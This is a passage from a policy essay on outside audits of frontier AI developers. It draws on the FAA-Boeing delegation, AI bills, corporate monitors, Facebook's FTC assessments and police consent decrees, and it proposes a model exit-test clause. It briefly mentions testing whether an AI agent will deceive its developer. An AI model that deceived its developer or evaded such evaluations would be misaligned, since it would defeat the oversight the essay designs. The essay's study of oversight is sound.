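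OpenAI's version may be easier to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had gained little support by June 2026, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

### Would outside approval make companies less responsible?

A safety lead who objects to a launch could be told that the government's testers have already passed the model. Managers might then cut the internal team, since its objections would no longer affect the decision. This worry is reasonable and helps explain why even companies that invite outsiders in insist that they remain responsible for safety. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and that the safety of its models remains its job. ITPro reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also holds each company responsible,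 saying that a company shouldn't release a product if it isn't confident in the product's safety.

Huang's rule works only if the company's confidence is justified. A company can be confident because it tested well or because it never ran a test that would have lowered that confidence.

The evidence from other industries is mixed. California's random workplace inspections didn't make firms careless, but the inspectors weren't approving products, so a firm couldn't cite their approval in its defense. Boeing could, and after the 737 MAX crashes it told the public that it had followed the FAA's usual certification process.

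Lawmakers can reduce the temptation by keeping the company liable after approval. Under Anthropic's framework, complying with federal rules would not protect a developer from liability under state law, and OpenAI's blueprint also opposes blanket protection. Liability is less useful against the worst disasters because, as Khan says, a court case afterwards can't undo them. A company could also require its safety lead to record a decision before seeing the outsider's. If the lead kept approving models that the outsider rejected, the board would know that the internal team needed help.

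### Would it give too much power to a few evaluators?

Microsoft's Satya Nadella wrote that this "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", but it isn't entirely clear what he meant. The Tribune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backs need for evaluators for AI systems* (2026) treats the remark as a warning about governance and quotes him asking for broad representation across countries and fields, including academia, while NDTV's *'Not Worth Pursuing If...'* treats it as a warning about a few companies controlling AI. Microsoft also sells AI, so it would have its own reasons to dislike rules written around its competitors.

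If only two or three groups can test for a hazard, an evaluator with a veto could delay the whole industry just because it was short of staff. Adding evaluators helps only if the rules for combining their verdicts are sensible. In a hypothetical example, three evaluators each miss a real danger 20% of the time and wrongly reject a safe model 5% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous model gets through | Safe model gets blocked |
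|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of the three may approve | 49% | 0.01% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 14% |

If a company can take a rejected model to the next evaluator, having three evaluators is much worse than having one. Requiring all three to approve a model catches far more dangers but blocks more safe models. In practice this gain in safety would be smaller, since evaluators who learned their methods together tend to miss the same things.

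Lehane correctly notes that the leading developers now largely set their own rules, and he argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power. But under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop some of the most important tests with the developers and rely partly on their measurements. Khan warns that whoever defines the test for AI that improves itself also defines what counts as dangerous. Developers could therefore keep most of the influence over what the rules mean, even if they lost the formal right to write them.

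### What happened when the FAA delegated work to Boeing

The FAA can't check every part of a new aircraft itself, so it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the work on its behalf. Under an older system, it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturer, who answered to the FAA. From 2009, Boeing had a broader authorisation under which it chose and managed the staff who acted for the FAA. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of about forty people oversaw them.

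The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it act on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set off MCAS on two flights, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

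Boeing's staff had seen a warning years earlier. According to the House transportation committee's final report (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond in four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test. They had the skill to understand the finding and a duty to the regulator, but the committee found no evidence that any of them, or Boeing, had told the agency.

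The Boeing employees doing this delegated work also depended on the company for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of them said they had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. An embedded evaluator whose employer depends on the developer could face similar but milder pressure.

The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval but not enough knowledge to use it well. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also recommended checking whether the FAA office had enough experienced engineers. Delegation probably contributed to the FAA's lack of knowledge, because engineers who mostly review other people's paperwork get less practice at engineering. Industry pay and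 staff turnover may also have contributed, and the investigations didn't separate these causes.

More expertise alone would not have been enough. The House committee also found cases where FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables. The experts had the skill to assess these issues but not the authority to decide them.

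The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS. It also took back some of Boeing's authority. From late 2019, FAA staff issued every new MAX's airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. From 2022 they did the same for the 787 because of manufacturing problems. Boeing's staff still did delegated work on designs, which is where MCAS had gone wrong, but Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. The law required the FAA to approve each engineer doing this work and banned Boeing's managers from interfering with it.

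In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The FAA itself had issued the aircraft's certificate. Taking final approval away from Boeing had not made its factory better at noticing missing bolts, and an inspector at the end of the line couldn't see behind every panel. An AI evaluator who tests only the finished model would have similar difficulty finding a fault introduced early in training.

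In September 2025, the FAA began to return some authority to Boeing, letting it issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks with the FAA. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production. Taking turns also lets a regulator compare the company's decisions with its own before handing over more authority. An AI developer and its evaluator could also take turns deciding on minor model updates, while the evaluator kept the final say on major releases.

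The comparison has limits. Aviation had decades of agreed standards when the FAA delegated this work, and investigators can usually establish why an aircraft crashed. Nobody has comparable standards for judging whether an AI agent will deceive its developer. The FAA also started with its own expertise, while an AI regulator would have to learn the methods from the companies it regulates and hire much of its staff from them. It might start as dependent on developers as the FAA became on Boeing, unless it did some of the tests itself.

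### Questions for a board member

The wording of a contract can suggest much more control than the board has. A director should ask:

- If the auditor finds something serious tonight, who hears first, and who could keep it from reaching us?
- Can we read the auditor's original report and question the auditor without management present?
- Who can delay a launch, and does the launch go ahead if that person can't be reached?
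- Does that power also cover training and use inside the company?
- Who can narrow the auditor's work, reject one of its people or dismiss it, and does that need our consent?
- If we overrule the auditor, may it tell a regulator or the public, and how soon?
- Who can check that a repair worked before the model goes back into use?
- When did anyone last stop or delay a model, and what happened to that person afterwards?
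- If the auditor left tomorrow, which of our employees could repeat its most important test, and could any of them stop a launch because of the result?

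## Writing the end of the arrangement

Apollo's four-month project at OpenAI will end on schedule, whether or not anyone at OpenAI can then repeat Apollo's tests. Legally required outside review can also end on a set date if the law has a sunset clause, under which the duty lapses unless legislators renew it. A review date requires someone to reconsider the duty by a set day, but the duty usually continues if they do nothing. Outside review can also end through an exit test, a stated condition that the company must meet before outsiders do less or leave.

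Of the ways to end the arrangement, only an exit test depends on what the company has learned to do. A fixed end date could fall when the safety team is at its strongest or just after half of it has resigned.

### What each ending encourages

A company can wait out a fixed term without refusing any requests. If evaluators ask for training logs in week 14 of a 17-week project and the company takes a month to prepare them, the logs will arrive after the project ends. The company can also delay a risky launch until the week after the evaluators leave. The evaluators may want another contract, and a list of unanswered questions would help them get one.

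Under a sunset clause, opponents of the audit duty can wait for it to expire. They only need the legislature to do nothing, which is easier than passing a repeal. A developer with two years left under the duty might spend its money on lobbyists instead of a permanent testing team. But people who want the audits to continue must produce some evidence that they work, which they wouldn't have to do if the rule were permanent.

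A review date favours the existing rule, which stays in place unless critics win a change. It achieves least when it only requires a report, since legislators can accept the agency's report without acting on it. Requiring a named official to decide by that date whether to keep the rule, and to publish reasons, would make the report harder to ignore.

An exit test gives the company a reason to train its own staff, because the auditors leave once it passes. But the staff may learn little beyond how to pass the test. The auditor, meanwhile, has a reason to delay a pass. If it earns $3 million a year from the work and also decides whether the company has passed, a pass would cost it that income. It could postpone the pass without lying, because a frontier developer will always have another weakness worth investigating.

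### End dates and reviews in AI law

Most AI laws that provide for outside review have no end date. The table gives the operative words.

| Law or bill | End date | What gets reviewed | Operative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Seven years after enactment | A plan for permanent oversight, yearly | "unless renewed by Congress" |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | The Act, in a yearly report from 2029 | "recommended updates to this Act, if any" |
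| California SB 813 | None | Criteria for approving verifiers | "Regularly review requirements and criteria" |
| California AB 1405 | None | Auditors' fees and the system for reporting misconduct | "Periodically review and update" |
| EU AI Act | None | The whole Act, by August 2029 and then regularly | "every four years thereafter" |

The exception is the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Its testing programme would end after seven years. The Department of Energy would test the most powerful models, and developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and the models themselves on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026 and faces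 the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

The seven-year limit looks more like a trial period than an end to oversight. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to send Congress a plan for a permanent system, including possible licensing rules, and then update it every year. The department would have up to 90 days to set up the programme, so the first plan might be based on only nine months of testing. Congress would have several updates before it had to decide on renewal.

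Another drafting problem is that the sunset clause sets an end date for the programme, but not for the developers' duty to take part in it or the ban on releasing a model without taking part. If Congress let the programme lapse, developers would still have a duty to join something that no longer existed. A court would probably find a sensible solution, but ending the duty and the programme together would be safer.

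The Illinois General Assembly requires a yearly report to legislators and the governor. The first report may contain little about audits, because the first audits may still be under way. A company can also leave the scheme if its revenue falls. At $480 million, for example, it would be below the Act's threshold and would not need an audit the next year. A company with falling revenue may well be cutting its safety team at the same time.

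Illinois will let a developer comply through a federal law instead, but only if that law requires outside audits of substantially equivalent strictness, so the developer would still be audited. If the federal law later weakened or expired, the state agency would have to update its guidance, so the Illinois audit should return.

California's SB 813 sets no end date for its voluntary scheme or for a verifier's approval, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier draft, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have approved outside bodies "for a renewable period of 3 years", so each would have had to requalify. Under the final law, verifiers file annual reports, and the state must write procedures for removing a verifier over matters such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. These provisions can end an auditor's approval, but they do not address whether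 a developer still needs auditing.

The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) does the same for California's registry of auditors, which becomes compulsory in 2029 for anyone auditing compliance with the state's AI laws. The legislature also weakened an earlier draft that barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can start negotiating the day after they finish.

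New York has no outside audit requirement to end. Developers there must review their safety plans annually, and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a new state office that will publish a yearly report on AI safety. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the office can also make rules, so it could respond to what it learns without waiting for a new law.

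The EU AI Act does provide an exit, but for individual models rather than companies. If the European Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, the developer can request a reassessment after six months, giving new and detailed reasons why the model no longer poses that risk. The request might succeed because newer models had overtaken the developer's own, even if its safety team was incompetent.

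None of these texts provides for ending outside review once a developer's own staff have shown that they can do the work, and no published proposal for frontier AI appears to do so either. Brundage and colleagues want audits to become deeper over time, and the FRONTIER Act's yearly capacity report would cover the supply of verifiers. The omission is understandable while outsiders are still negotiating for access. But if a company can never earn a lighter review, it has one less reason to build the skills.

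### Corporate monitors

American prosecutors have long sent outsiders into companies for a fixed time. A company that settles a criminal case over bribery or money laundering, for instance, may have to accept a monitor, usually for two or three years. The engineering company Siemens agreed to up to four years after its 2008 bribery settlement, and the bank HSBC agreed to five in 2012.

The end date can usually be changed. In a 2008 memo, Craig Morford, then acting deputy attorney general, wrote that most agreements should let the government extend a monitor's term if the company had not met its obligations, and end it early if changed circumstances made the monitor unnecessary. Prosecutors added a year to the three-year monitorship of the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, and in 2025 they ended two monitorships of the mining company Glencore ahead of schedule.

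In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, who led the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told prosecutors to limit settlement agreements to three years except in exceedingly rare cases, and to check regularly whether an agreement could end early. The reasons he suggested for ending one early included a lower risk of misconduct, the repairs the company had made and the maturity of its compliance programme. This comes close to an exit test based on internal capacity, but it leaves "maturity" to the prosecutor's judgement.

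Galeotti also addressed the monitor's incentive to prolong the work. A second memo called for a cap on monitors' hourly fees, budgets approved in advance, and meetings at least twice a year between the monitor, the company and prosecutors. An AI developer could adopt all of these measures. But a tight budget may stop a monitor from following up something unexpected, so the monitor would need a way to request more time, and someone other than the company would need to decide whether to grant it.

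There is little evidence on whether companies stay reformed. In 2009 the GAO found that the Justice Department had no measures of how well such settlements worked. HSBC's case shows why outsiders find it hard to judge. Prosecutors dropped the charges in December 2017, when the five-year settlement ended. Journalists later used leaked bank reports, known as the FinCEN Files, to report that HSBC had moved money for a Ponzi scheme in 2013 and 2014, after it signed the settlement. HSBC said it had met its legal duties. An appeals court let the monitor's report stay secret, so the public can't tell whether the bank's own staff got better at spotting such customers.

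Monitors are also backed by prosecutors, who can revive the charges if a company misbehaves before the agreement ends. Evaluators lack that backing, so Anthropic and OpenAI would mostly risk embarrassment if they dismissed their evaluators. The closest AI equivalent to such a monitor would be one appointed in California's case against OpenAI.

### Facebook's twenty years of assessments

A long arrangement can also fail. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private, then repeatedly allowing others to see it. The settlement, final in 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for twenty years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

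While this order was in force, an app developer collected data on up to 87 million people through a personality quiz and passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this in December 2015. PwC nevertheless concluded in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Journalists reported the full story in 2018.

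Megan Gray explained part of the problem in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018). The orders required assessments, which can rest heavily on management's claims about the company's controls. An assessor could confirm that Facebook had a procedure for checking apps without establishing whether it caught bad ones, and eighteen more years of such assessments would not have corrected this.

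In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new twenty-year order. This time the assessor had to do its own sampling and testing and could not rely mainly on management's word. The FTC could approve or remove the assessor, who also had to report every quarter to a board committee. According to the FTC, the new assessor had found significant gaps in the privacy programme by 2023, although the company disputed the FTC's wider case against it. This suggests that more thorough testing helped, but the new order changed several things at once, and the company's systems had changed too.

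The original order had one feature that is useful for AI. Its twenty-year term would restart if the government went to court over a violation, so Facebook could safely wait for the order to expire only if it complied. But the order didn't reward Facebook for becoming good at privacy, because doing well on one assessment didn't exempt it from the next.

Two years is also a long gap between assessments. If a safeguard fails at a random moment in that gap, it will on average have been broken for a year when the next assessment begins. With yearly assessments the average is six months, and with quarterly ones it is about six weeks. The failure can last longer if the assessor misses it, as PwC did.

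### Police departments after federal supervision

Court supervision of American police departments usually ends with something like an exit test. Since 1994 the Justice Department has been able to sue a police department over a pattern of misconduct. Many cities settle by promising reforms that a court supervises and a monitor checks. A common condition for release is two years of substantial compliance.

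In *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (2015), Joshua Chanin studied what happened in police departments after supervision ended. Supervision had been effective at making departments change, but they found it harder to keep the changes, and the results varied between cities.

In Washington, the rules lasted better than the rest of the reform. The city auditor's *The Durability of Police Reform* (2016) found that the police still had sound policies on the use of force, and that the old pattern of excessive force had not returned. But investigations of force had become worse after the department merged its specialist investigation team into another unit. Michael Bromwich, who led the review, had been the monitor during the supervision, so he was partly judging how well his own work had lasted. That might have inclined him to be lenient, which makes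 the criticism more credible.

Davis, Henderson and Ortiz of the Vera Institute of Justice reported in 2005 that most of Pittsburgh's police reforms were still in place after supervision ended, including a computer system that flags officers with worrying records. The chief who had brought in the reforms lost his post in 2006, when a new mayor took office. An early check like this one can't show whether a reform will survive a change of leadership.

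In 2015, The Washington Post and the television programme Frontline looked at ten departments with enough data. Officers' recorded use of force rose in five of them during and after the agreements, and fell or stayed the same in the other five. Some of the rise may reflect better record-keeping, but the figures don't show clear success after two decades of supervision.

Oakland shows how a staged exit from police oversight can work. When the city settled a lawsuit in 2003, it expected about five years of oversight. In 2022, a judge found the police close enough to compliance to begin a one-year trial period with lighter review. Within months, outside investigators reported that the department had mishandled misconduct by a sergeant, and the judge extended the oversight. The police chief accused the monitor of trying to keep his own job. Whether or not the chief was right, the court could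 still act on the problem because it had begun a trial period instead of ending oversight outright.

Police work differs from AI development in most respects. Officers do much the same job each year, and a city can't move its police to a country with friendlier rules. But the pattern in Washington could easily recur at an AI developer. A company could keep an excellent published safety framework for years after breaking up the team that knew how to test for deception.

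### A model clause

The clause below is for a contract between a frontier developer and an outside auditor. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. **Minimum term.** Full outside review lasts at least two years and covers at least two major releases. If the company takes more than ten working days to supply records that the auditor is entitled to see, the extra days are added to the term.
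2. **Exit test.** The company may then ask for reduced review if, two years running, it passes all four parts of a test. Its staff must already have listed at least 80% of the serious faults that the auditor finds, repeat the auditor's main tests without help, and show that no serious fault has returned from a cause they already knew about. In an unannounced drill, its safety lead must be able to stop a launch.
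3. **Decision.** A separate assessor, whom neither the company nor the auditor chooses or pays directly, decides whether the company has passed and publishes the reasons. The auditor gives evidence but has no vote.
4. **Reduced review.** For the next two years, outsiders repeat a random sample of the company's tests every six months and continue to receive its incident reports.
5. **Return to full review.** Full review resumes within 14 days of a serious incident, a model reaching a new capability level, a failed sample check, or the departure of more than a third of the company's safety testers within six months. The auditor or the assessor can declare that one of these has happened.
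6. **Last independent check.** Before outside review ends, a team that has not worked for the company in the past two years tests its newest model and its safety procedures. It publishes the result. The auditor and the company keep their records for ten years.
7. **Legal duties.** Nothing in this clause ends a review that the law requires.

Two years gives the auditor time to see how the company handles a difficult launch as well as an easy one. Requiring two releases stops a company from qualifying during a quiet period when nobody tested the safety lead's authority. Adding the days lost to delay means the company gains nothing by handing over records late.

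The company has to pass every part of the exit test because averaging the scores would let a skilled team make up for a safety lead with no power, or the reverse.

It has to pass twice because it could pass once by luck when there are few faults to count. The table shows the chance of passing the 80% part of the test if the auditor finds 25 independent faults each year.

| Share of such faults the staff can really find | Pass one year | Pass two years running |
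|---|---|---|
| 70% | 19% | 4% |
| 80% | 62% | 38% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |

A company at 70% would pass a single test almost one time in five, but would rarely pass two in a row. A company exactly at 80% would probably need another try, which is acceptable because the requirement keeps weaker companies from passing. These figures don't account for blind spots that the staff share with the auditor.

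Having a separate assessor decide whether the company is ready addresses the conflict of interest of an auditor who would lose $3 million a year by agreeing that it is. It also protects an honest auditor from suspicion of dragging out the job. A pooled fund could appoint the assessor. Where there is no such fund, a university or a government institute might do so.

Reduced review tests whether the company keeps up its standards when fewer people are watching, as Oakland's trial period did. Boeing and the FAA issue aircraft certificates in alternate weeks, which serves a similar purpose. If checks took place every six months, the next one would start about three months after a lapse, on average.

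The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, has a similar scheme under which workplaces with strong safety systems can be exempted from routine inspections. OSHA rechecks them every few years and can still inspect after a serious accident or complaint. The GAO found in 2009 that some sites had stayed in the programme after deaths there, with little documented follow-up. In an AI contract, a serious incident should therefore restore full review automatically, and the company can argue afterwards that it was a false alarm.

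The company shouldn't be the only judge of whether a model has reached a new capability level. A manager who knows that reaching it will bring back the auditors has a reason to find that the model falls just short. The contract should name the level in advance, such as the ability to carry out a complete cyberattack without human help, and let outsiders test whether the model has reached it. Staff departures are also a reason to bring back the auditors, because a company that loses the people who passed the exit test may no longer have their skills.

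The last check needs new people because the old auditor may have trained the staff it would be judging. In a related rule, California's AB 1405 bars registered auditors from evaluating a system or process they materially designed. The check may cost several hundred thousand dollars, judging by estimates for a level 1 audit, and it could show that everyone involved has been wrong for two years. Keeping the records gives a later auditor a starting point if full review has to return.

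A company and its auditor can agree to drop any clause that becomes inconvenient. Publishing the clause would make dropping it embarrassing, and requiring a regulator's consent to changes would make it difficult. The seventh part makes clear that Illinois would still require a yearly audit of a developer that passed the exit test.

### If the skills go out of date

The best objection to an exit test is that AI changes too quickly for the result to last. A team could pass in spring and, by autumn, be running tests that find no problems because they no longer measure the right thing. The company would by then have no auditors, and having passed would give it false confidence in its safety.

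The exit test can allow for some of this by measuring how staff deal with an unfamiliar system. The assessor could give them three weeks with a kind of model they have never tested, without any ready-made tests, and see whether they work out what could go wrong. A team that does this well is more likely to cope with new models than one that has memorised the faults of earlier ones. But the exercise can only include surprises that somebody has already thought of.

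The capability trigger is meant to deal with the rest, but it may come too late. A model might gain a dangerous ability that neither the company nor the six-monthly check tests for, so the first sign would be an incident. Bringing back full review also takes time, because new evaluators have to get to know the company. A standby contract with named evaluators who visit during reduced review would shorten that delay.

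Outside auditors can fall behind too, and Facebook's assessments show that a standing arrangement can be wrong for years. But auditors who work with several developers may see a new kind of fault at one company before it appears at another, and a company that relied entirely on its own staff would lose that early warning.

Ending all outside review is therefore hard to justify for a developer building the most capable models. The company could use the clause to take over routine work one hazard at a time. If its staff had passed for cybersecurity but not for biology, outsiders could stop rerunning the ordinary cyber tests while continuing full review of the biological ones. They would still visit every year with tests the company had never seen. A complete exit makes more sense for a developer that has stopped training new frontier models, because its staff could catch up with the models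 it already has.
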